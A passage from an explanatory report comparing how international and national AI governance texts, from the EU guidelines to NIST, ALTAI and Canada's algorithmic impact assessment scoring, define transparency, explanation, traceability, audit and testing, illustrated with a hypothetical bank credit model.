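Traceability remained part of transparency. Developers should document their data sets, labelling, algorithms and decisions "to the best possible standard", which is less absolute than the draft's requirement. The final text adds that traceability facilitates both auditability and explainability, so the same records can be used to audit a system and to explain a decision such as a refusal. Explainability now covers the technical process and the related human decisions, such as why an organisation uses the system. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with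 an AI system and what it can and cannot do.

Auditability became the first item under accountability. The group kept most of its earlier definition but replaced monitoring and verification with "assessment". It also added that systems "should be able to be independently audited" in applications that affect fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones. This is firmer than the draft, which had only urged developers to strive for auditability, particularly in critical contexts, but an organisation can meet the requirement without any audit taking place. The group said only that evaluation by internal and external auditors, and the availability of their reports, "can contribute" to trustworthiness.

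The guidelines' paragraph on auditability also covers trade secrets. It states that auditability does not necessarily mean information about business models and intellectual property must always be "openly available". Moving audit from transparency to accountability mattered here because a demand for audit could look like a demand for publication when audit was a form of transparency. Under accountability, a company can show its model to an auditor in confidence.

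The final EU guidelines partly met Loi's request for help with conflicts between values. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a law firm's summary, lists the tension between competing requirements among the subjects the final text expands on. Organisations should reason through and document each trade-off, and should not proceed with a system in its existing form if they find no ethically acceptable trade-off. The guidelines also call for protecting whistle-blowers, NGOs and trade unions that raise concerns, which would help Loi's sceptical minority. But the paragraph on auditability omits the earlier remark that regulators lack the tools to audit, and it does nothing to provide the skills without which Loi thought accountability would be pointless.

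### Can an audit replace an explanation?

Explicability remained one of the four principles, with a new clause on black boxes. The group acknowledged that explaining why a model produced a particular output "is not always possible". In such cases "other explicability measures" may be required, such as traceability, auditability and transparent communication about the system's capabilities, provided that "the system as a whole respects fundamental rights". How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

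The wording suggests that audit is a substitute for explanation, since the three measures are described as "other" ways to achieve explicability and are called for where explanation fails. A sensible argument for this is that people often want an explanation as a sign that a decision was not arbitrary, and an independent examiner may be better placed than they are to establish that. As the example of the bank's opaque neural network showed, the examiner can do this without an explanation of the model. A convincing but false explanation would be less useful to the applicant than such an examination. Insisting on explanation in every case could also rule out a more accurate system, and the final guidelines accept that explainability and accuracy may have to be traded against each other.

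Yet the same paragraph also calls for explicability because nobody can properly contest a decision without such information. An audit report would be of little use to the woman whom the bank refused, since she would learn that the model is sound on the whole, but not that the missed payment counted against her. Traceability might help her more. If she can see the 31 stored values, she can spot a false one without knowing its weight. But she still couldn't argue that the model gave a true value too much importance.

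The alternative is to make audit a separate duty, as it is under accountability. There, a system's effect on fundamental rights determines whether it needs independent audit, regardless of whether it can be explained. The Dutch student finance agency's profile used three factors that anyone could understand, yet it took external audits to establish that it discriminated. If audits had been required only where explanation failed, the agency could have declined one by arguing that its rule was clear.

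This reading also has a difficulty, because the black-box clause would give a bank no new duty for a credit model. Traceability and communication are already parts of the transparency requirement, and systems that affect fundamental rights must be auditable anyway. The clause's only effect would be to excuse the missing explanation. For less serious uses, it might also require an audit that the accountability section would not.

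The rest of the guidelines suggests that the excuse is narrow. People should be able to demand a suitable explanation of a system's "decision-making process" whenever it significantly affects their lives, and a bank can describe that process even if it cannot say why one output was 0.17. The group also kept, almost unchanged, the draft's statement that we must be able to understand why a trustworthy system behaved as it did. That statement is hard to reconcile with the clause, and the guidelines do not resolve the conflict.

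Reading audit as a separate duty fits the document as a whole better and avoids a bad incentive. The clause has no test for when explanation is impossible. If audit were a full substitute, a bank could make explanation impossible by choosing a neural network over a slightly less accurate scorecard, then meet its duty with records it had to keep anyway. The clause is most defensible for systems with no explainable alternative of comparable quality, but even then the person affected loses something that an audit does not replace. Nor does the clause override legal duties. The Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and the American rules on refusal letters both require an explanation, however complex the model is.

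The group turned the guidelines' questions into the ALTAI checklist in 2020, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to the seven requirements.

### The OECD and UNESCO

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and the G20 soon endorsed them. Gasparotti (2019) compared the principles with the European text in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* and found no major difference, except that the European text was clearer and more detailed. The difference in detail matters for audit, which none of the OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI mentions.

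The "transparency and explainability" principle calls for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". In the 2019 version, this information should enable people affected by a system to understand the outcome, and enable those it harms to challenge the outcome based on the factors and logic behind it. The accountability principle was a single sentence, under which organisations and individuals "should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the other principles. Traceability was placed under robustness, security and safety, which suggests that its main purpose was to find out why a system had failed.

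In 2024 the OECD moved traceability to its accountability principle. The duty covers data sets, processes and decisions, and its purpose is "to enable analysis of the AI system's outputs and responses to inquiry". The wording barely changed, but the move connects the records with the people who must answer for the system. The traceability duty is the closest the OECD comes to audit, and it does not specify who may inquire, which criteria apply, or whether the organisation must give anyone access.

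The 2024 revision also made the ability to challenge an output less dependent on explanation. Organisations should provide plain information about data sources, factors, processes or logic "where feasible and useful". Under a separate item, which lacks that qualification, they should provide information that lets people challenge an output that harms them. An opaque system might therefore be exempt from the first item but still subject to the second. The OECD does not specify what would satisfy the second item without the first, and the European black-box clause leaves the same gap.

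The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021, was more explicit. Under "responsibility and accountability", it calls for oversight, impact assessment, audit and due diligence mechanisms, and says that "both technical and institutional designs should ensure auditability and traceability". AI systems should therefore be audited as well as designed to allow audits. The Recommendation also says that auditors should look in particular for conflicts with human rights norms and threats to the environment. Those criteria are broad, but neither the OECD nor the final European definition of auditability gives any.

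In UNESCO's text, explanation and transparency share a principle of their own. If a system affects someone in a way that is not "temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk", a meaningful explanation should accompany the decision, or the outcome does not count as transparent. The level of explainability should suit the context, and privacy, safety and security may limit it. But no clause allows an audit instead, so an organisation could not easily use the text to argue that audited systems need no explanation.

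| | Explanation | Traceability | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft (2018) | Explicability; transparency | Technical methods; transparency questions | Explicability; technical methods; one accountability question |
| EU final text (2019) | Explicability; transparency | Transparency | Accountability; black-box clause |
| OECD (2019) | Transparency and explainability | Robustness, security and safety | Absent |
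| OECD (2024) | Transparency and explainability | Accountability | Absent |
| UNESCO (2021) | Transparency and explainability | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility and accountability |

The UNESCO Recommendation mixes the terms in one place, its chapter on ethical impact assessments, which lists auditability, traceability and explainability as oversight mechanisms that enable the assessment of "algorithms, data and design processes". The European group had used the same phrase to describe auditability. Explanation in this chapter is meant for the examiner, although elsewhere in the Recommendation it is meant for the person affected.

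None of these texts is binding. They influenced the terms used in later laws and national frameworks, but a citizen could not have used any of them to compel an audit.

### What the surveys could count

By 2019 there were so many guidelines that researchers began to count what they contained. In the Berkman Klein Center interview *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard, recalled collecting them in "a clutter of open browser tabs and printouts". She said the same vocabulary kept recurring, but she questioned how similar it really was.

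In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published the best-known count of principles in AI ethics guidelines, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. They analysed 84 documents and sorted the contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, and responsibility appeared in 60.

Jobin and her co-authors grouped explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure under transparency, so their total of 73 would count a document that asked only for the publication of source code the same as one that asked only for explanations to patients. They reported that the documents differed in what they wanted disclosed, why, and by what means. They placed accountability under responsibility, and the guidelines rarely defined either word.

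*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) classified the contents of a smaller set of 36 documents at two levels. At the upper level, whose headings people usually quote, 94 per cent of the documents contained the theme "transparency and explainability" and 97 per cent contained accountability. The requirements are separated only at the lower level, where transparency and explainability are distinct principles and accountability includes one principle for evaluation and auditing, another for impact assessments, and a third for "verifiability and replicability". The third principle is that a system should behave the same way under the same conditions and reveal enough about its operation for others to validate it, which is close to evaluability.

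They counted audit under accountability, as the final European text does. Jobin and her co-authors discussed it mainly as a way to achieve transparency, as in the European draft. Neither headline figure is therefore a count of the guidelines that required audits. Jobin's team found that proposals for audits and auditability as a route to transparency came mostly from data protection authorities and non-profit organisations, while companies tended to propose technical solutions.

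## 2019 to 2026: How national frameworks define the terms

Governments that had signed up to "transparency and explainability" still had to tell their banks and ministries what to disclose, whom to explain decisions to, and whether anyone would check. They tried to do this in national frameworks. Most of these frameworks reuse the international vocabulary, so their headings look alike, but the text under the headings differs.

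### The American framework's three questions

The most precise definitions come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. In 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, which helps organisations manage the risks of AI systems they build or use. The OECD's policy database entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary and non-binding.

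NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable". Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how the system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

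| | NIST's definition, in short | Question | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it | What happened? | Version 4.2 returned 0.17, the policy required a refusal, and officer 118 reviewed it |
| Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation | How? | The way the model combines 31 inputs into a probability |
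| Interpretability | The meaning of the output, given what the system is for | Why? | The applicant looks too likely to default, mainly because of her credit use and a missed payment |

"What happened" describes the bank's log better than its website, but the definition covers both. It also includes design decisions, training data, the model's structure, its intended uses, and who decided to deploy it and when. The framework has no heading for traceability, which the OECD and the European guidelines name separately.

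NIST's definition is less clear about who should receive this information. It refers to "individuals interacting with such a system", whether or not they know that they are doing so. That last clause probably covers a loan applicant who only filled in a form. An auditor or a journalist does not interact with the model in any ordinary sense. NIST adds that the information should suit the person's role and knowledge, which could include auditors but does not guarantee them any information.

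NIST and the ACM use "explainability" and "interpretability" in nearly opposite ways. For the ACM, interpretability covers procedures and explainability covers specific decisions. NIST addresses a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, and a lack of interpretability by communicating why it made a particular prediction. The same refusal letter from the bank therefore counts as explanation for the ACM and as interpretation for NIST.

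Transparency and explanation overlap in one place. Under transparency, NIST suggests attributing a system's decisions to particular subsets of its training data, which many researchers would call a way of explaining a model. NIST also acknowledges that an organisation may have to trade predictive accuracy against interpretability. It says the organisation should make that trade-off in a transparent and justifiable way, but doesn't say which to prioritise. A bank that chose a neural network over a simpler scorecard would therefore have to be open about that choice, even if it could not explain the network.

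NIST does not list auditability among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It mentions audit under explainability, where it says that explainable systems can be documented, audited and governed more thoroughly. NIST also says that accountability "presupposes transparency", but the chapter does not give outsiders a right to examine anything.

NIST gives testing a much stronger position. It treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base that supports the other characteristics. It takes its definition of validation from the international standard ISO 9000: confirmation by objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. NIST also says that anyone who reports accuracy should use clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, and should document the method. This amounts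 to a requirement of evaluability, though NIST doesn't use that term. The bank would struggle to satisfy it because its 2,000 past borrowers include no applicants it refused.

The chapter leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer draft that NIST released for comment until 6 October 2026. The draft develops the method further by setting out four stages by which an organisation can build an assessment to suit its own objectives, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. Such an assessment may well fit the bank's model better. It also lets the bank choose the criterion by which others will judge it, as the European draft did.

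The definitions are under revision. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those subjects bears on the three questions, but the passage on fairness, which opens with equality and equity, seems more likely to be affected. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, renamed the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, with "SI" standing for super intelligence. Because the successor is still a draft, the 2023 wording remains current.

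### Frameworks that name audit

The second edition of Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), added robustness, reproducibility and auditability to the measures companies can take. It defines auditability as a system's readiness for assessment. By that definition, the bank's model becomes auditable once its log, version history and documentation are in order, even if no one ever audits it. Under the European guidelines, too, a system can count as auditable without being audited.

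The edition also gives companies some choice. It recommends a risk-based approach, in which they identify the features with the greatest impact on stakeholders and then consider which measure would do most to build trust. A bank might conclude that its customers put more trust in a clear refusal letter than in an audit file they will never see. Even if it is right, trust is an awkward test for whether to keep audit records, because they are most useful when they show that someone's trust was misplaced.

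Singapore has done more than most countries on testing. *Governing Intelligence*, a scholarly account of its approach, emphasises standards and "audit-like frameworks" and calls AI Verify the world's first testing framework and toolkit for AI governance. It recommends the approach to other countries only if they allow for differences in their institutions. *Examples of international principles*, from Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission, lists eleven principles for AI Verify, with transparency and explainability as separate entries. The list doesn't include auditability, but it does include "repeatability/reproducibility", which an auditor relies on when rerunning stored decisions to check that the results are the same.

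The 2020 framework still covers what Singapore calls traditional AI, meaning models that make predictions from historical data, such as logistic regression and decision trees. It would apply to a credit model. A separate document, AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), covers systems that generate text or images. It notes that these systems involve several layers of technology, so it may not be obvious who is responsible for what. This is hardly a problem for the credit model, but an auditor of the bank's chatbot might need records from the model's developer and the cloud host as well as from the bank. The foundation suggests borrowing from the way cloud and software companies already divide such duties.

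Japan prefers the term "verifiability", which it uses in documents from its draft principles of 2017 to its AI Guidelines for Business. The term is closer to evaluability than to Singapore's "readiness", because verification requires a definite claim to verify. Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (2019) are vaguer. They combine fairness, accountability and transparency in one of their seven principles, and no heading refers to audit or verification.

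Under China's 2019 governance principles, as quoted in English in *A Scoping Review of Transparency and Explainability in AI Ethics Guidelines* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024), developers should continuously improve the transparency, interpretability, reliability and controllability of their systems, to make them more traceable, more trustworthy and "easier to audit and monitor". Unusually, this treats interpretability partly as a means to audit, whereas the European black-box clause brings in audit where explanation fails. The sentence does not mention the people affected by a system's decisions. It also requires continuous improvement without setting a threshold, so it would be hard to show that any particular system had fallen short.

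The ethical norms that China issued in 2021 list auditable, supervisable and traceable as goals but do not specify who does the auditing. China's algorithm filing rules come closer to specifying this, since companies file with an authority. The filing contains the company's own description of its system, which provides transparency towards the state but amounts to an audit only if officials compare the description with the system.

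In Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 made "explainability, intelligibility and auditability" one principle. Brazil's earlier national strategy had only repeated the OECD's headings, as the Victorian list shows, so the bill added auditability. The three words closely resemble the trio in the European draft of December 2018. Like the draft, the bill as introduced keeps audit next to explanation, while accountability, responsibility and full reparation for damage form a separate principle. Because "and" joins the three terms, a company under scrutiny could not easily offer one in place of another. Read literally, though, the bill has the same difficulty as the draft with neural networks that nobody can explain.

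Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, describes traceability, explainability and auditability as three dimensions of algorithmic transparency. She does so in the preface to *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (Belli and Gaspar, 2025), a collection edited for a coalition at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. This grouping does no harm as a way of sorting concepts, but it becomes a problem if a duty of "transparency" lets a company choose which dimension to supply.

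### Five allies, six shared words

In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, Probasco and Curlee (2023) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, examined national AI guidance to see whether the United States and its allies mean the same things by the principles they share. The title refers to a swordsman in *The Princess Bride* who tells a companion that a word he keeps using may not mean what he thinks.

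They considered members of NATO, the Quadrilateral Security Dialogue or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that ranked among the 15 largest investors in AI and had published high-level AI documents defining ethical terms. Nine countries qualified, and they chose five for geographic diversity: Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They generally preferred documents from the highest executive authority. They labelled the passages on trustworthy AI and grouped the labels over several readings.

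Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Audit and testing did not make the list. The sharpest differences concerned explanation, on two points: who should receive it, and what it should cover. The table combines their findings for four of the countries with the texts from Singapore, China and Brazil. (Canada's directive on automated decisions, which grades its demands by the impact of a system, binds only the federal government.)

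| | Transparency | Explanation | Audit | Testing | Who should receive the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | What happened; notice that AI is in use | How the system works and why it gave a result | No separate requirement | Validity and reliability, as the base for everything else | People interacting with the system, and "others, as appropriate" |
| United Kingdom | Notice that AI is in use | The logic involved, and the result | Records to an "auditable standard" | Statistical accuracy | Affected people, staff who rely on the system, auditors and outside reviewers |
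| Australia | Notice; "responsible disclosure" | The outcome | No separate principle | Reliability and accuracy | Users, creators, legal representatives and the public |
| Japan | Notice that AI is in use | The outcome | Verifiability | Accuracy, before release and during maintenance | Decided case by case |
| Singapore | A principle of its own | A principle of its own | Readiness for assessment | A toolkit; reproducibility | Stakeholders, as the company sees fit |
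| China | Continuous improvement | Continuous improvement of interpretability | Systems easier to audit; "auditable" as a goal | Continuous improvement of reliability | Nobody named in the 2019 principle |
| Brazil | Named as a principle | Explainability and intelligibility | Auditability, in the same principle | Reliability and robustness | Nobody named in the principle |

Probasco and Curlee point out that broad descriptions of the audience, such as "the public" or "others, as appropriate", may outlast changes in technology but cover people with very different levels of understanding. A developer could also face frequent requests from parties with varied motives. The British guidance is the most specific. It says developers should consider children and other vulnerable people when they prepare explanations, and people should be able to discuss a decision with "a competent human being".

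Some of the UK's apparent strictness comes from the choice of documents. Probasco and Curlee's summary table has 18 specific points. All five countries share two of them, telling people that they are dealing with AI and handling security through risk management. The UK has 14, and no other country has more than nine. But the UK's entries come from the data protection regulator's detailed guidance to practitioners, while some of the others come from short statements of principle. Probasco and Curlee acknowledge this mismatch and call their comparison "admittedly imperfect".

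Other comparisons picked different texts for the same countries. For the UK, Hooper and Lunn used a framework for automated decisions in government, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission used a white paper on regulation. For the United States, Probasco and Curlee used a 2020 executive order with budget-office guidance, Hooper and Lunn used an ethics guide for the intelligence services, and the commission used an executive order of October 2023. None of the three used NIST's framework as the American text, although Probasco and Curlee borrowed its definitions to separate transparency from explainability. The phrase "the American definition" is therefore ambiguous unless the document is named.

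Hooper and Lunn compared ten countries, using the first suitable document that a Google search returned for each. The passages on transparency and explainability came to 1,791 words in total, 601 of them from one country. One passage they quote comes from a Bavarian broadcaster's guidelines for its own use of AI. They found more discussion of explainability than of transparency, and attributed this to transparency being an umbrella term. The result depends heavily on which documents were selected, and the sample is small and uneven, so it is weak evidence of what governments want.

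The documents also kept changing. Three of those in the CSET study were substantially revised or supplemented with new documents during the research. Japan has since issued its AI Guidelines for Business, so the phrase "case by case" comes from an older text. NIST's framework now has a draft successor. An early draft of the original framework included a table matching its terms with those of the OECD and the proposed EU law, but NIST left it out of the final version. Probasco and Curlee found this understandable, given how often the other texts changed.

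None of the three comparisons covers India's 2025 guidelines or South Korea's AI Basic Act. From South Korea, the Victorian list includes only older human rights guidelines, which name transparency and accountability but have no heading for explanation or audit.

### Where the differences change a developer's work

If the bank wants to use its credit model in several of these countries, it should check which texts apply to private lenders before it compares definitions. Australia's principles and NIST's framework are voluntary, and Japan's 2019 principles and 2022 guidelines are not legally binding. The American executive order of 2020 covers federal agencies. Among the documents in the CSET study, only the British guidance interprets a law that binds the bank.

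Comparing only AI documents makes the United States look more lenient than it is, because the comparison misses Regulation B, a credit rule that already governs the reasons given in American refusal letters. That rule is more useful to the woman who was refused credit than NIST's three questions are.

*Ethics Without Teeth* (2026) separates declarative, procedural and institutionalised ethics by how enforceable they are. It covers 54 declarations, 45 of them national, and reports "universal adoption" of accountability against 75 per cent for transparency. The study compares four regions and calls a principle dominant in a region when more than half of that region's declarations contain it, so 75 per cent probably means that transparency was dominant in three of the four. A single researcher recorded whether each principle appeared in a declaration's list, without coding what the text required.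 A country that asks for independent audits under accountability would therefore score the same as one that merely asks people to be responsible.

Some differences would create real work for the bank. If it had to explain only outcomes, as in Australia or Japan, the refusal letter might be enough. If it also had to explain operations, as in the American approach, it would need to add a general description of how the model works. Canada's rules for government also call for an explanation of the training data and, where relevant, how the developer collected it. A bank that never recorded where its data came from cannot supply that afterwards. Offering a conversation with a competent person, as in Britain, requires trained staff. The loan officer who reviews a refusal also needs an explanation that covers when to distrust the estimate.

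The bank could meet much of the list by building for the most demanding country and using the result everywhere, since nothing stops it from offering a conversation in Japan. But this fails where requirements conflict. Probasco and Curlee warn that one country may expect an explanation to contain certain data while another considers including it a threat to privacy or security. For instance, a detailed account of the training data might reveal something about the bank's earlier customers.

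Israel's 2023 policy, which Hooper and Lunn quote, defines explainability as the ability to explain how a system operates "or to provide the reasons" for a specific decision. Because of the "or", the bank could meet this definition by publishing a description of its model, without ever telling the woman about the missed payment. NIST separates "how" from "why", which would make the omission clear. The Israeli policy also warns that broad explainability requirements might be technically complex, expensive and bad for innovation, so the flexibility may be deliberate.

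The frameworks' audit provisions differ mostly in their labels. "Readiness for assessment", "auditable standard", "easier to audit" and "auditability" all call for roughly the same records from the bank, and one well-kept log would largely satisfy all four. Whether these records come under transparency, explanation or accountability matters little, unless the text lets a company choose among measures, as Singapore's does. The bank's position would change if a named outsider had a right to see the log. Among the principles and guidance here, the British guidance comes closest to this, because it lists auditors and external reviewers among those who should receive a sufficient explanation. But an auditor would want the records as well, since the bank prepares the explanation itself.

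The countries differ mainly in how much help they give with testing. The United States and Singapore offer methods and tools, while others use a term such as "reliability" and leave developers to work out how to test for it. Australia, the UK and the US include accuracy as a principle, but Canada and Japan do not. Probasco and Curlee suggest that those two may have left it out because it seemed too obvious to state. None of these texts sets a pass mark for a credit model, so the bank would have to set its own.

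## 2019 to 2026: Checklists, impact assessments and technical standards

Principles such as "systems should be auditable" leave open which form a bank should fill in or which document it should publish. From 2019, expert groups, governments and standards bodies specified such details through questionnaires, scores, graded levels and lists of things to disclose. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually answers the questions itself, so the reliability of the answers depends heavily on whether anyone else can check them.

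### ALTAI's two questions about audit

In July 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned the seven requirements of its 2019 guidelines into self-assessment questions in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. It had tested an earlier version in the second half of 2019 through fifty in-depth interviews with companies and two public questionnaires. Like the guidelines, *ALTAI* puts traceability and explainability under transparency, and auditability under accountability.

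| | Questions in ALTAI | What a truthful "yes" from the bank would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Six, including whether the organisation can trace which data and which model or rules led to a decision, and whether it logs its decisions | It keeps records like the log entry for the refused loan |
| Explainability | Two: whether it explained the decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users to see if they understand | Its loan officers receive explanations |
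| Auditability | Two: whether it has mechanisms that facilitate audit, and whether independent third parties can audit the system | An audit is possible |

The traceability questions are the easiest to check, because an outsider could pick one refusal and ask the bank for the data and model version used in that decision.

ALTAI's two explainability questions mention only a system's users, whom ALTAI distinguishes from "subjects", the people the system affects. The introduction to the questions says that organisations must, as far as possible, explain decisions to the people affected so that they can contest them. But a bank that trained its loan officers well and sent applicants refusals with no explanation could still answer yes to both questions.

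Neither auditability question covers whether anyone has audited the system, against which criteria, or what they found, so a bank whose system has never been audited can truthfully answer yes to both. The next set of questions, on risk management, includes whether the organisation foresaw "any kind of external guidance or third-party auditing processes". A meeting with a consultant would count as external guidance, so an organisation could answer yes without planning an audit.

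ALTAI also repeats the guidelines' clause on black boxes, but changes "other explicability measures", which include auditability, to "other explainability measures". The new wording makes audit a kind of explanation, although the group's glossary defines an audit as an independent examination of required properties, and such an examination need not explain anything.

In 2021, Markus Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system still in development. They found most of the list usable, but thought the developers could disregard some questions on human agency and transparency.

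*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) examined how far the result depends on who answers. The online version of ALTAI converts the answers into a score for each of the seven requirements. The three researchers used it to assess a product recommender that a Norwegian second-hand marketplace had bought from a supplier. They practised on one requirement, discussed their difficulties, and then each completed the whole list alone. Two senior employees of the marketplace completed it together.

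The marketplace's staff gave their own system the highest transparency score, about 4, although they could not answer several questions about its internals. Their technical lead explained that they had "bought standard off-the-shelf products". Two of the researchers gave it about 3, and the third gave it zero. The tool has no "don't know" option, so all four assessments include guesses. The marketplace staff's answers on accountability scored only 1.0 to 1.5, which suggests that they were not simply flattering themselves.

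Tokas and colleagues conclude that the scores are not objective measurements. They valued the exercise as a way to structure discussion and reveal concerns, but the marketplace called it "very little useful" for judging the recommender's quality. One of the tool's standard recommendations, a "stop button" to abort an operation safely, makes little sense for an online shop. The study covers a single system. Because the researchers deliberately worked without the supplier's documentation, it shows what the many organisations that buy their AI can expect from ALTAI, but not how well the tool works for a developer that knows its own model.

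### Canada's score

Answers to ALTAI have no legal consequences, but in Canada's federal government the answers to a similar questionnaire determine what a department must do. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from March 2019 and has applied to all new systems since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive covers systems that support an official's decision about a client as well as those that replace the official. Before launching such a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels.

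The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 points and those about effects on people for 52. The remaining 62 points cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, including consultations, audit trails, recourse and whether the system produces reasons. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The final score as a share of 169 determines the impact level: up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

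In November 2025 the immigration department, IRCC, published its assessment of a model that helps process applications to extend study permits. The model can find an applicant eligible, but an officer still checks for security and criminality and makes the final decision. The model cannot refuse anyone, and it sends an officer every file it does not find eligible. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports a raw risk score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. The calculation with the current maximums is as follows.

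```
mitigation       69 / 77     =  89.6%   (at least 80%, so deduct 15%)
current score    58 x 0.85   =  49.3
share of total   49.3 / 169  =  29.2%   (26% to 50%: Level II)
```

This agrees with the level IRCC published. The deduction made no difference here, since 58 points without it would be 34 per cent, which is also Level II. (The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows that IRCC modified the record in March 2026, so the scores may have changed.)

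The deduction would move some systems to a lower level. A project with 49 risk points scores 29 per cent, which is Level II, but the deduction would reduce its score to 24.6 per cent, which is Level I. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* shows which requirements the department would then avoid. These requirements are from the 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025 with the stated aims of more transparency, better testing and stronger accountability of senior officials.

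| | Level I | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | A plain-language notice in every channel through which people use the service |
| Explanation | A published explanation of common results | An explanation to the client with every refusal |
| Peer review | None | Review by at least one qualified expert before launch, or publication of the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal |
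| Publication | The results of the assessment | The results of the assessment, and the full review or a plain-language summary |

The department's own answers about its safeguards can thus remove the requirement for an outside expert to review the system. The head of the department must also approve Level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve Level IV systems.

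Adding up points also means that a system with all 52 points for its effects on people and none elsewhere would score 31 per cent, or Level II. In practice, a system that harmful would almost certainly score points for its data and the type of decision. But even the maximum points for both effects and data come to 63 per cent, which is only Level III.

Uncertainty about risks also lowers the level. The Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. For a mitigation question this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for a risk question, it treats an unknown risk as the lowest one. ALTAI's online tool makes people guess when they don't know, but it doesn't direct them to a particular answer.

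Scores are also not comparable across versions of the questionnaire. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* documents, an employment insurance system with 30 risk points is at Level I. In another Government of Canada assessment, an employment insurance system with only 27 points is at Level II, probably because the two assessments used different editions with different maximum scores.

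### What the published assessment leaves out

IRCC used a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of yes-or-no questions, because it is easier to explain than a black-box model. But the officers who handle the files don't know the rules. Immigration News Canada reports that IRCC withholds them on purpose so that officers rely on their own judgement instead of deferring to the system. In its assessment of a work permit system, IRCC (2023) stated that the rules "may not be disclosed to the public", to protect the integrity of the immigration system. A model can therefore be explainable in principle even when hardly anyone outside the team that built it receives an explanation.

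The duty to explain does not fill this gap, because it applies only to refusals. It does not cover an applicant who waits months longer because the model sent her file for manual review.

Under these conditions, the peer reviewer may be the only person outside the department who can compare the rules with the published claims about them. Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed another IRCC work permit model. According to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, their task included validating IRCC's impact assessment. They were independent of IRCC but not of the government, and Level II requires no more independence than that.

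The directive also provides for audit in the stricter sense. If a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it when needed for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outside parties to do the same. This is much stronger than ALTAI's question about whether third parties can audit a system, because the department must secure access in advance. The Norwegian marketplace had no comparable access to its recommender's documentation. The clause appears under "Transparency", where the European experts had placed audit in their 2018 draft. The placement does no harm here, because the clause specifies the right and who holds it. However, the right belongs to the government, so an applicant or a journalist cannot invoke it.

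### Levels for users and a list of what to disclose

Technical standards take a different approach from Canada's single score. IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineers' association IEEE, grades the transparency of autonomous systems, including software such as chatbots as well as robots. Alan Winfield and colleagues, who worked on it, described the draft in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency* (2021). It has separate scales for users, the public, bodies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each runs from 0 to 5, and a system can score high for one group and low for another. The scale for users looks like this when applied to the bank's loan officers:

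| Level | What users receive | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A number on a screen |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, with example scenarios | A manual |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Practice on invented applications |
| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done | "Why 0.17?" |
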